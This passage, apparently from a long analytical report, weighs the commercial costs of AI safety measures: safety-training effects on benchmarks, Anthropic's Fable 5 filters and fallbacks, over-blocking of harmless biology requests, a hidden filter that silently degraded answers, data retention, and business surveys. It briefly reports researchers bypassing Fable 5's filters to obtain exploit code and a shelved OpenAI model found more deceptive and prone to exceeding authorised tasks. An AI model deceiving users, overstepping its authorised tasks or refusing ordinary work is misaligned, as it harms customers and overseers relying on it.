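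Some of the drop in scores may be noise. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so the researchers could do only one per model and can't tell how much two identical runs would differ. The ordinary text had also been tuned to do well on several of these tests, so adding almost anything to it might have lowered the scores. Still, this is one of the better-designed experiments, and it found that scores fell slightly.

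Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, report what looks like a huge gain. They added a stage between pretraining and post-training, in which base models learned from a mixture of safety questions and general ones. Every example followed the same pattern of working out the goal, the relevant knowledge and the likely consequences. On three Qwen3 models, the success rate of harmful requests fell by 72–81%, while general scores rose:

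| Model | General score before | General score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 77.1 |

By the simple before-and-after definition, this is a negative tax of up to 29 points. But only a quarter of the questions were unsafe. The rest included ordinary tasks such as maths problems, and a base model trained on such tasks will get better at them.

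The researchers varied the share of unsafe questions in the 4B model's training data while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The model stayed easy to misuse when trained only on general questions. When trained only on unsafe ones, it never complied with a harmful request, but it refused many harmless ones and its general score fell. They chose 25% unsafe questions as the best balance. That is sensible for a developer who wants both safety and ability, but it doesn't show that the safety questions raised the general score.

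### A fairer test

Other results from Zhao and colleagues bear more directly on the question. To see whether safety survives later training, they fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 examples, using only safety examples in one version and only general examples in another. Subtracting the general score of the second version from that of the first shows what happens when safety examples take the place of general ones. A positive number means that the safety examples did more for general ability:

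| Starting point | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, learning from its own reasoning | +0.8 | +6.8 | +2.0 |
| Base model, learning from Claude's reasoning | +2.9 | +3.2 | 0.0 |
| After safety mid-training | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| After another group's safety pretraining data | +0.7 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| After Tice and colleagues' alignment data | −1.9 | −1.3 | −1.1 |

For the base models, training on safety examples worked at least as well as training on general ones in all six comparisons. This is the best evidence here that safety training can improve a model relative to a fair baseline. Working out what someone wants and what an answer might lead to could plausibly be good practice for other problems.

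But the advantage mostly disappears, and sometimes reverses, in models already trained on safety data. Perhaps a model learns something useful only from its first training on safety reasoning. If so, the finding matters little to a company whose models already get plenty of safety training. The 6.8-point gain might also reflect poor general examples, since the 4B model wrote the reasoning in them itself.

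Most of the other differences are small enough to be chance. The researchers used at most 300 questions from each test, and gaps of a point or two are common with samples of that size. Researchers often neglect this problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

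The general scores also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, which is among the drawbacks a business is most likely to notice. A model could match its rival on every test in the table and still annoy more customers by refusing more of these requests.

All these models are far smaller than the ones businesses mostly pay for. Anthropic's 2022 results and Young's theory both suggest that safety training should reduce performance less in larger models, but a proper test would need two versions of a leading model that differ only in their safety training. The closest available pair is Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with and without certain safeguards. Both have the same safety training, so comparing them can't show how that training affected performance.

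## What filters, data retention and delayed releases cost

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different filters, so comparing them is a good test of how filters affect a product. Anthropic released both on June 9, 2026, at the same price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anyone can buy Fable 5, which filters requests on several subjects. Anthropic sells Mythos 5, which lacks some of those filters, only to vetted users, who at launch were mostly people who defend computer networks.

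### How the filters work

The filters are classifiers that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. At launch, when a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user got a notice. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a *fallback*, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5.

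The filters seem to work well. One of Anthropic's outside testers found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the tester used 30 publicly known tricks for getting around safeguards. The filters also took a lot of work. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

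Anthropic deliberately flags many requests that it believes are harmless. A request to find security holes in a program could come from its owner or from an attacker, so Anthropic's classifiers let a request through only if it looks clearly safe. Anthropic calls the harmless requests that get blocked a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The identical prices don't show what buyers would pay to have the filters or to remove them, because Anthropic decides who can buy the version with fewer filters. Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, predicted in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) that the first document most corporate security teams would share would be a list of prompts that bypass the fallbacks. This hints that these teams don't want the fallbacks, since people don't usually try to bypass a feature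 they wanted to buy.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives test scores for the versions released in November 2026. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its filters on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the filters had little if any effect on that test. But Anthropic lists only Mythos 5.2's scores for hacking and protein design, presumably because Fable's filters would divert most of the tasks.

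### Why most blocked requests are harmless

A *false positive* is a harmless request that a safeguard treats as harmful. Even an accurate classifier produces many false positives when harmful requests are rare.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. It therefore blocks more than 50 harmless requests for every harmful one, even though it lets 99.5% of harmless requests through.

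The table shows what happens if the classifier or its users change:

| Classifier and users | Harmful requests caught, per million | Harmless requests flagged, per million | Harmless flagged per harmful caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier above | 95 | 5,000 | 53 |
| Wider margin: catches 99%, flags 2% of harmless requests | 99 | 20,000 | 202 |
| Better classifier: catches 95%, flags 0.075% of harmless requests | 95 | 750 | 8 |
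| The original classifier, with vetted users who send one harmful request per million | 0.95 | 5,000 | 5,300 |

Widening the margin catches four more harmful requests but flags 15,000 more harmless ones, or 3,750 for each extra catch. If each false positive costs the customer $1 in lost value, customers lose $3,750 for each extra catch. That is well worth it if one of those requests could help somebody make a pathogen, but the customers who bear the cost get very little of the benefit.

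It makes sense for a supplier to remove a filter for users it has vetted, because nearly everything the classifier flags for them is harmless.

Anthropic's figure of under 5% is for sessions, which can contain many requests. If each harmless request independently has a 0.5% chance of a false positive, a session of ten requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one, and a session of 200 has a 63% chance. The chance for a long session is probably lower in practice, because false positives cluster on certain subjects, which a session about shoe sales may never touch. But Anthropic sells Fable for jobs that last hours or days, and the figure counts a two-minute chat as much as a three-day coding job, so fallbacks could affect well over 5% of what customers spend.

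### Who pays for the fallbacks

If a share s of a customer's sessions fall back to a model worth v times as much to it as Fable, the customer loses

s × (1 − v)

of the product's value. Suppose the weaker model is worth 60% as much. A customer with fallbacks in 5% of its sessions then loses 2%. A biology firm with fallbacks in 80% of its sessions loses 32%. If Fable simply refused these requests, v would be zero and the losses would be 5% and 80%, so the fallback makes the filters much cheaper for both customers.

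For advanced biology, 60% may be too high. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 sped up parts of its drug design work about tenfold.

The supplier's loss of sales can be larger or smaller than the customer's loss of value. Suppose Fable without filters is worth $100 to each customer, and a rival's unfiltered model is worth $90 at the same price. With filters, Fable is still worth $98 to the average customer, who stays, but only $68 to the biology firm, which leaves. The supplier then loses all of that firm's spending instead of 32% of it.

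When Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the overblocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. On August 7, Anthropic announced a fix in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It had rewritten the rules for which subjects the classifier should flag and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

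The change was a great help to people asking about symptoms or lab results, and to students and doctors. But the classifier still flagged virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Some invented customers show how uneven the improvement could be, if the weaker model is again worth 60% as much:

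| Customer | Fallbacks at launch | Value lost | Fallbacks after August | Value lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary business, with a quarter of its fallbacks in biology | 5% | 2% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Medical clinic | 60% | 24% | 9% | 3.6% |
| Drug developer | 80% | 32% | 80% | 32% |

An 85% cut in false positives can therefore fail to help the worst-affected customers. They may have gained a little from a separate change, since biology requests now fall back to the newer Opus 5.

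Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5, and still has filters for biology and hacking. A drug developer's main remedy is to apply to Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists, which offers models with looser filters. Security teams have a similar programme. If Anthropic accepts the application, the drug developer loses some time to paperwork instead of 32% of the product's value. The filters still hurt legitimate customers that can't pass the vetting or don't apply.

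### A filter that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with one more filter, for requests about developing advanced AI models. Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that the model silently gave worse answers to people suspected of building competitors. Anthropic expected the filter to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After users complained, the company apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Requests that the filter flags now go to a weaker model with a notice, as with the other filters.

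In a statement quoted by frb1 in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic told developers that it had hidden the filter because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses. A visible filter therefore has to be more robust and takes longer to get right. A hidden filter can cover fewer requests and cause very few false positives, so making this one visible meant that more harmless requests would set it off.

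The hidden filter did very little harm by the measure used for fallbacks. If 5% of Fable's answers are poor for ordinary reasons and the filter makes another 0.03% poor, the filter causes only about one in 170 poor answers. But customers can't tell which answers the filter made poor. A firm that develops AI would get many more of these than average, and might spend days looking for a fault in its own code.

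An announced fallback mostly lowers W, the value of the work the system is allowed to do. A silent fallback can raise f, the rate of uncaught failures, because customers get no warning that an answer needs checking. If they respond by checking everything more carefully, it also raises K, the cost of supervision. So the backlash is some evidence that buyers value auditability, even when it comes with more false positives. But the people complaining were mostly AI developers, who had the most to lose from this filter and are unusually good at drawing attention to their complaints.

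### Thirty days of data

A classifier that looks at one request at a time can miss an attack spread over hundreds of them. Partly for this reason, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all customer inputs to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and all the models' outputs. It said it would not train models on the data, would log every time a person viewed it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

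Many businesses want *zero data retention*, which means the supplier keeps nothing after answering a request. Some had already negotiated it with Anthropic. According to Forrester, the new rule overrode those agreements for Fable 5, and customers could not opt out.

Some firms can treat retention as an ordinary cost. For example, a firm that sends 10,000 documents a day will have 300,000 in storage if each is kept for 30 days. If they have a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking each year, and a leak would cost $50 million, the expected cost is $50,000 a year. A firm that gains $1 million a year from Fable should accept that cost. But a law firm that has promised its clients that no outside company will keep their papers can't use Fable for those papers, however small the risk.

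Microsoft is the best-known firm to have limited its use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that it restricted employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the policy. The limit applied to the internal version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Free Press Journal notes that employees could still use all the other Claude models there because those had zero retention. This is unusually clear evidence of the policy's effect, since Microsoft kept buying Anthropic's other models and avoided only the one with the retention policy. Microsoft still offered Fable 5 to its own customers, according to Telecomlive's *Microsoft is not the only company ‘warning’ about using Anthropic Claude Fable*, which also reports that other companies were wary.

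GitHub, which Microsoft owns, turned Fable 5 off by default for businesses at launch, so a company's administrator had to enable the model before employees could use it (GitHub, 2026). In August, GitHub made it a general rule that open-weight models and any model that requires data retention would be off by default (*Global model policy generally available*, 2026). Fable 5.1 had the same default when it arrived in September (GitHub, 2026).

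A firm that really wants Fable can get past this setting, since an administrator can change it quickly. But it will stop firms that never look at it, or whose administrator doesn't want to explain the change to the legal department. Customers with zero retention on Microsoft's Azure cloud had more to do, because Anthropic told them to create a separate subscription for the models.

Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that retention "carries real costs for us with customers". The size of these costs is hard to estimate. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47%. Mowshowitz lists retention as one reason for the weak quarter, along with the unpopularity of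 several Opus models, a strong rival model from OpenAI and possibly the season.

Anthropic's later behaviour is better evidence that the rule was expensive. It is building Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run automated monitoring on data kept in the customer's own storage. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero data retention. Anthropic's decision to accept weaker monitoring of these customers in the meantime is hard to explain unless the rule was losing it business. If the new system works, it will keep most of the protection and give far fewer customers a reason to object.

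### Why Fable 5 disappeared in June

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

The government imposed the order, an export control, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's filters. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit code, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

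The government thought Anthropic's filters were too weak, so any sales lost during the suspension weren't the result of too much caution. To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company admits that this classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

That could be a good trade for the supplier. Suppose a model sells for six months before a better one replaces it. A 19-day suspension removes about 10% of that time. If stricter filters reduce sales by 0.5%, they pay for themselves if they cut the chance of such a suspension by at least 5 percentage points. The required cut is larger if customers switch to the supplier's other models in the meantime, as many of Anthropic's presumably did. Those customers still lost something. For example, a ServeTheHome writer's development project stopped abruptly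 because the older Opus models were much less accurate at it.

This commercial argument for safeguards doesn't depend on customers wanting them, but it does require governments to be fairly predictable. Anthropic says US government testers agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but the old ones had not prevented the order. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions of dollars to a similar order.

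### Filtering compared with waiting

Anthropic estimates that waiting for a better biology filter would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months.

Suppose again that a model sells for six months, or 26 weeks, and that customers use the weaker model whenever they can't use the new one. For the average customer, a filter that diverts 5% of sessions throughout that period is as bad as waiting 1.3 weeks for a model without the filter. For the drug developer, with 80% of its sessions diverted, the filter is as bad as waiting about 21 weeks.

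Most customers should therefore prefer a broad filter now to even a two-week delay, while a drug developer should prefer a delay of several months if it would get an unfiltered model at the end. Because a delay affects all customers and a filter mainly affects a few, a supplier will usually earn more by filtering unless those few spend a great deal. Anthropic's decision is consistent with that.

Anthropic had already tried delaying a general release when, in April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations, a number that grew to about 150 in June. The public got a model of that class, Fable 5, about two months later. Forrester thought a general release was inevitable, because a company about to sell shares would not leave its most capable model unsold indefinitely.

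Anthropic's prospectus suggests that delays are expensive. Anthropic told investors that models less than six months old had brought in over 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter, and that its precautions could slow it down relative to rivals. At that share, third-quarter revenue of $17 billion would include more than $13.6 billion from models that new.

But a delay wouldn't put all of that money at risk. Customers tend to move to the newest model, so a company that releases models often gets most of its revenue from recent ones. If a model came out a month late, most customers would probably keep paying for the previous one. If 5% of the $4.5 billion a month spent on new models went elsewhere during that delay, Anthropic would lose about $230 million. The warning about precautions is also weak evidence on its own, because companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus.

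Delaying releases did no obvious damage to Anthropic's revenue. Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, when the company was withholding Mythos Preview from most customers and then lost Fable 5 for most of June. It grew by only 47% in the third quarter, when Fable 5 was on sale throughout. Revenue might have grown even faster in the spring without the delay, but other factors clearly mattered more.

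OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

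A model with these faults is a danger to its own buyer, unlike a model that knows too much virology. A firm that let the model into its accounts would be among the first to suffer if the model exceeded its instructions or misreported what it had done. Many customers would probably have chosen to wait if they had seen the test results. The wait was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The commercial cost could grow if such delays become routine, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company's stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases.

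## What businesses say they want and what they buy

Whether a filter or a delay pays off commercially depends on how much customers value the safety it provides. The simplest way to find out is to ask them, and government statisticians have asked many thousands of firms why they don't use AI.

### Why firms say they don't use AI

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms that considered AI but don't use it to pick their reasons from a list. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's advisory AI Council, analyses the answers for 2025. Of these firms, 70% named a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% worries about breaching data protection and privacy. Only 18% said AI wasn't useful to them.

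In a survey of European firms with at least ten workers, excluding those in farming, mining and finance, only about 6% named privacy as a reason for not using AI. That is about half of the 11% that gave reasons. About 20% of firms already used AI, and the remaining 69% had never considered it.

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers a much wider group, and asks every business that doesn't expect to use AI in the next six months why not. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses responded between November 2025 and February 2026, a response rate of around 10%. In North Carolina, 63% of businesses without plans to use AI said it didn't apply to them, and 22% cited privacy or security, according to Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*. The state is probably a fair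 guide to the country, since its businesses use AI about as much as the national average (NC Department of Commerce, *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*).

*AI Adoption Research* (2026), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers 3,500 firms with at least five employees. Interviewers telephoned them in early 2025 and asked what was preventing them from adopting AI, or had prevented them in the past.

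| Reason | EU: considered AI but don't use it | North Carolina: no plans to use AI | UK: all firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No use for it | 18% | 63% | 71% |
| Lack of expertise or knowledge | 70% | 22% | 60% |
| Unclear law or regulation | 54% | – | 28% |
| Privacy or security | 53% | 22% | – |
| Cost | – | 7% | 23% |
| Ethical concerns | – | – | 22% |

A dash means there is no comparable figure. The surveys differ most on whether firms have any use for AI, largely because they covered different firms. The North Carolina survey counts a plumber who has never thought about AI as "not applicable", and the EU survey doesn't ask such a firm why it doesn't use AI. Most firms without AI haven't thought about it either, and a safer model would not make them customers.

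Firms that could become customers name a lack of expertise more often than legal or privacy worries, and they name cost less often. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) breaks down Eurostat's 2025 figures by firm size. For every 100 medium-sized firms that named a lack of expertise, 76 named privacy and 54 named cost. For firms with more than 250 employees, the corresponding figures were 90 and 53. Large firms spend the most on AI, so their greater concern about privacy should count for more than their number suggests. But 55% of large EU firms already use AI, and Eurostat doesn't ask those firms what nearly stopped them.

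Among EU firms that had considered AI but not adopted it, the share with privacy worries also rose, from 49% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. The share could have risen without any firm becoming more worried, if the least worried firms adopted AI during the year and so left the group.

The answers a survey offers also affect its results. Neither Eurostat's list nor DSIT's includes unreliable output. The closest option in the American survey is that the technology isn't mature enough, which 13% of the North Carolina businesses chose. YouGov's *Will AI replace traditional software tools for small businesses in the UK* did offer reliability as an answer, and it ranked first. Among small firms that use business software, 65% named the reliability and accuracy of AI as a top barrier, followed by data security and privacy at 51% and regulation at 33%. These firms already buy software, so they are closer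 to being AI customers than the average firm. The official surveys probably underestimate how much reliability matters to buyers.

### How much ethical concerns matter

DSIT also asked firms how significant each barrier was. Ethical concerns came first, with 80% of the firms that had them rating them significant. The department's summary therefore describes ethical concerns as more significant than a lack of need or skills. But only 22% of firms had ethical concerns at all. Multiplying the two percentages gives a rough estimate of how many firms each barrier seriously held back:

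| Barrier | Firms naming it | Of those, rated it significant | Share of all firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No use for AI | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

Ethics is about as important as cost, and well behind skills. 18% is still a lot of firms, and they may be willing to pay to protect other people, but it isn't clear that AI companies' restrictions would satisfy them. When DSIT's interviewers asked about the wider risks of AI, firms often talked about job losses and less contact between people, neither of which would be prevented by, for example, a filter on virology questions.

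These answers are from early 2025. The government has since repeated the survey in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). In the first survey, only 7% of the firms that used AI had agents, and firms were more likely to report significant barriers to using agents (32%) than to using AI for text (18%).

### Caution in finance

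Banks and insurers should be the best customers for restricted AI because they have money, strict regulators and a lot to lose from mistakes. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, survey these firms every two years.

In the 2024 survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms rated how much various things limited their use of AI:

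| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, security and robustness | 19% | 32% | 30% |
| Lack of talent or skills | 25% | 32% | 24% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% |
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23% | 29% | 10% |

The Bank called safety, security and robustness the greatest constraint apart from regulation. By these figures, skills were at least as important, because the same share of firms named each and more called skills a large constraint. But safety and being able to explain what a system did both matter far more to these firms than to the ordinary firms in the other surveys.

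By 2026 most of these firms were using agents. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports on the regulators' latest survey, published in October. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, 80% of the firms had deployed agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected an agent to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions on its own.

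Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, so 2% is roughly two firms. Allowing for chance, the true share is still unlikely to be above about 7%. This is good evidence that financial firms want controllability, because they are giving up some of what the agents could do to keep it. But the firms set these limits themselves and may well loosen them if the agents improve.

Regulated firms' own checking processes often delay their AI projects. The Bank of England held three roundtables with such firms in late 2025, described in its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that cautious risk departments and traditional methods of validating models were slowing deployment, and that the Bank recommended minimum standards for outside AI suppliers. A supplier that made its model easier to validate could therefore win business sooner. The complaint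 was not about a lack of restrictions, and more restrictions would help only if they gave risk departments less to check.

Other obstacles have little to do with the model. A global survey of the industry, summarised in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, found that poor data, old computer systems and a shortage of skilled people still hinder adoption. Making a model more controllable wouldn't give it access to customer records split across incompatible databases.

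### What firms do after they have answered

Economists distinguish *stated preference*, what people say they want, from *revealed preference*, what they choose when they have to give something up to get it. A manager can tell a pollster that safety is essential without spending any money on it.

In 2024, 79% of financial firms called transparency and explainability a constraint of some size. In the 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances, according to 凤凰网. Firms apparently value being able to see how a system works, but most will buy one even if they can't.

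Businesses may buy AI systems they can't inspect because they have little choice. If no supplier offers a system that a bank can fully inspect, the bank's purchase of an opaque one shows only that it prefers that system to none. The bank might still pay for inspection if a supplier offered it.

Firms spend staff time checking AI output. In DSIT's survey, 67% of the firms that used AI reported significant human input or checking, and only 2% reported none. Most of the firms that DSIT interviewed in depth called human checks critically important, but only a few had a procedure for them. Usually the person who had used the AI also checked its work. At one small firm, this meant proofreading a blog post, which takes much less staff time than "critically important" suggests.

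Businesses can, however, predict their own AI use accurately. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared businesses' expected AI use with their actual use six months later. In 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. The reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. So firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI, but their explanations of why deserve less trust, and the claim that safety helps sell AI depends mostly on such explanations.

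### How to measure what buyers would pay

Firms' purchases are also hard to interpret because each AI model combines several selling points. A bank that chooses Claude gets its coding ability, guardrails, price and availability on Amazon's cloud together.

A *choice experiment* can separate the parts. Researchers show buyers pairs of imaginary products that differ in price and in one or two features, and ask which they would choose. Suppose the products are the same except that one comes with an independent audit. When the audited product costs $5 more per user each month, 70% of buyers choose it. When it costs $10 more, 55% do. A standard model of such choices assumes that

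ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b × premium

where P is the share of buyers who choose the audited product. The two results give b = 0.13 and a = 1.49. Half the buyers choose the audited product when the premium is a/b, or about $11.50, so that is what the audit is worth to a typical buyer.

Because "safety" can mean different things, researchers would have to test fewer invented facts, no data retention and a block on some virology questions as separate features. If the earlier formula for N is right, most firms will pay for the first two, shoe shops will pay nothing for the virology block, and vaccine makers will want a discount for it. If ordinary firms paid a premium for the block, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

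A well-known weakness of such experiments is that people are more generous with imaginary money. The results also depend on who answers. An engineer may care mainly about how well the model codes, while a lawyer at the same firm may be able to veto the purchase over privacy, so averaging their answers wouldn't predict what the firm does.

A supplier could get better evidence by varying real prices. For instance, it might offer longer audit logs as a paid add-on, vary the price at random between customers, and see who buys them. Suppliers have a commercial reason to run such tests, but they also have a reason to keep the results to themselves.

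### Why customers change supplier

Switching AI suppliers costs a firm money, so its reasons for switching are more believable. Kahn describes several such switches from 2025.

The software company Figma built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, then chose Claude for a product that turns written instructions into working apps. Its head of AI products said that Anthropic's code generation was "consistently impressive". Microsoft used only OpenAI's models in the AI assistant for its office software until it switched to Claude for spreadsheets and presentations because Claude was better at them. The switch is especially good evidence that performance drove the choice, because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and had a financial reason to stay with its models.

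Novo Nordisk, the drug company, tried many models before it built a system around Claude for writing up clinical trials. The system cut the time needed to compile a report from at least 12 weeks to 10–15 minutes. Novo Nordisk has strict regulators and presumably would not use a model it considered unsafe, but the benefit it described was speed.

In the same article, the clearest example of safety winning customers comes from Salesforce, whose clients thought Claude was more secure. That makes one good anecdote for security and at least three for performance. The sample is tiny, and because the article is about Anthropic's success, it includes no firms that left Anthropic.

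All of these accounts could be true if buyers treat security as a minimum requirement. For example, a hospital's security team might reject any model that scores below 7 out of 10 on its tests, and the hospital might then buy the best of the models that pass.

| Model | Security | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 90 |
| B | 7 | 85 |
| C | 9 | 80 |

The hospital buys B. The supplier of A would win the contract if it raised its security score by one point. The supplier of C would gain nothing by raising its score from 9 to 10, and should work on quality instead. The value of extra security therefore depends on whether it brings a model up to the hospital's minimum score. Once every leading model meets that minimum, security stops affecting which one the hospital buys, although the hospital would still rule out a model that fell below it.

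Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, described reliability in similar terms. She told Kahn that doing what the customer asked shouldn't be a big advantage over competitors, but that "right now in AI, it is".

Microsoft's later limit on its employees' use of Fable 5 also fits. Good performance had won the business, but the lawyers still would not overlook the data-retention rule.

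Many firms keep their old supplier when they add a new one. Figma kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features, and IBM combined Claude with other models in its own coding tool. A firm with several approved suppliers can send each task to whichever model does it best or most cheaply, so quality and price matter every day, while security matters mainly when the firm approves a new supplier or a supplier changes its terms.

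Price may become more important. Kahn reported in December 2025 that most businesses would pay extra for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks, but that this could change as models became more alike. IBM's chief commercial officer thought that IBM's tool would not have satisfied users without Claude, but would probably have been too expensive if built only on Claude. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reported that some companies were looking for cheaper models by the time Anthropic first filed to go public. A few of the cheapest are Chinese open-weight models.

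### Anthropic's growth

People who argue that safety helps sell AI usually point to Anthropic. Nolan puts its revenue at about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 12 times as much as a year earlier.

Anthropic's share of the business market is harder to measure. In 2025, Menlo Ventures published survey data that put it at about a third, compared with 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it profits if people believe these numbers. OpenAI disputed them and pointed out that it had more than a million business customers, while Anthropic had about 300,000.

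Figures that both companies gave investors in mid-2025 are more useful. They covered revenue from firms that build the models into their own products through an *API*, a connection that lets one program use another. Anthropic reported $3.1 billion and OpenAI $2.9 billion, although Anthropic had far fewer customers overall.

Safety is only one explanation for this success. Claude led almost all public coding tests for most of 2025, and many of these customers wanted AI for coding. Axios credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on businesses, when OpenAI was also building products for the general public. Amazon, which has committed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, made Claude easy to use on the world's largest cloud service. Any of these other advantages could have made a company with average guardrails grow quickly.

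Anthropic's prospectus refers only conditionally to customers drawn by the company's "safety-focused positioning", whereas Daniela Amodei, one of its executives, said outright that guardrails "drove demand". Lawyers routinely hedge the claims in a prospectus, so the difference doesn't show that Amodei was wrong. But investors can't tell from that wording how much of the revenue depends on safety.

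Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47% partly because the second rate is measured against a larger base. The rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Anthropic added about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so the third quarter was weaker, but by much less than the drop in the growth rate suggests. If it had added $6.8 billion again, growth would still have fallen to 59%.

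Mowshowitz attributes the weak quarter partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. According to prediction markets, the news lowered Anthropic's value by only about 4%, which Mowshowitz says is because people already knew about that period. This is one informed writer's judgment, without data on why particular customers spent less.

If the judgment is right, it supports the view that customers mostly buy quality. Anthropic's reputation for safety didn't obviously get worse between the spring and the summer, so it can't easily explain why growth slowed. It could still explain why Anthropic had so many business customers in the first place. The data-retention rule also arrived in June. To the extent that it hurt sales, a safety measure slowed growth.

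In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and its fastest growth of the year came in the following quarter. If many customers had been paying for the company's promises to the world, some of them should have left, though they may never have heard about the change. The growth fits the idea that customers who buy Claude for its safety mean safety that protects the customers themselves.

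### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Anthropic could learn a lot from its own sales records. Salespeople often note why a customer chose their company or a competitor, and a company can compare those notes with what the customer later spent. Notes from lost sales would be the most useful, because articles about a successful company rarely cover the sales it lost.

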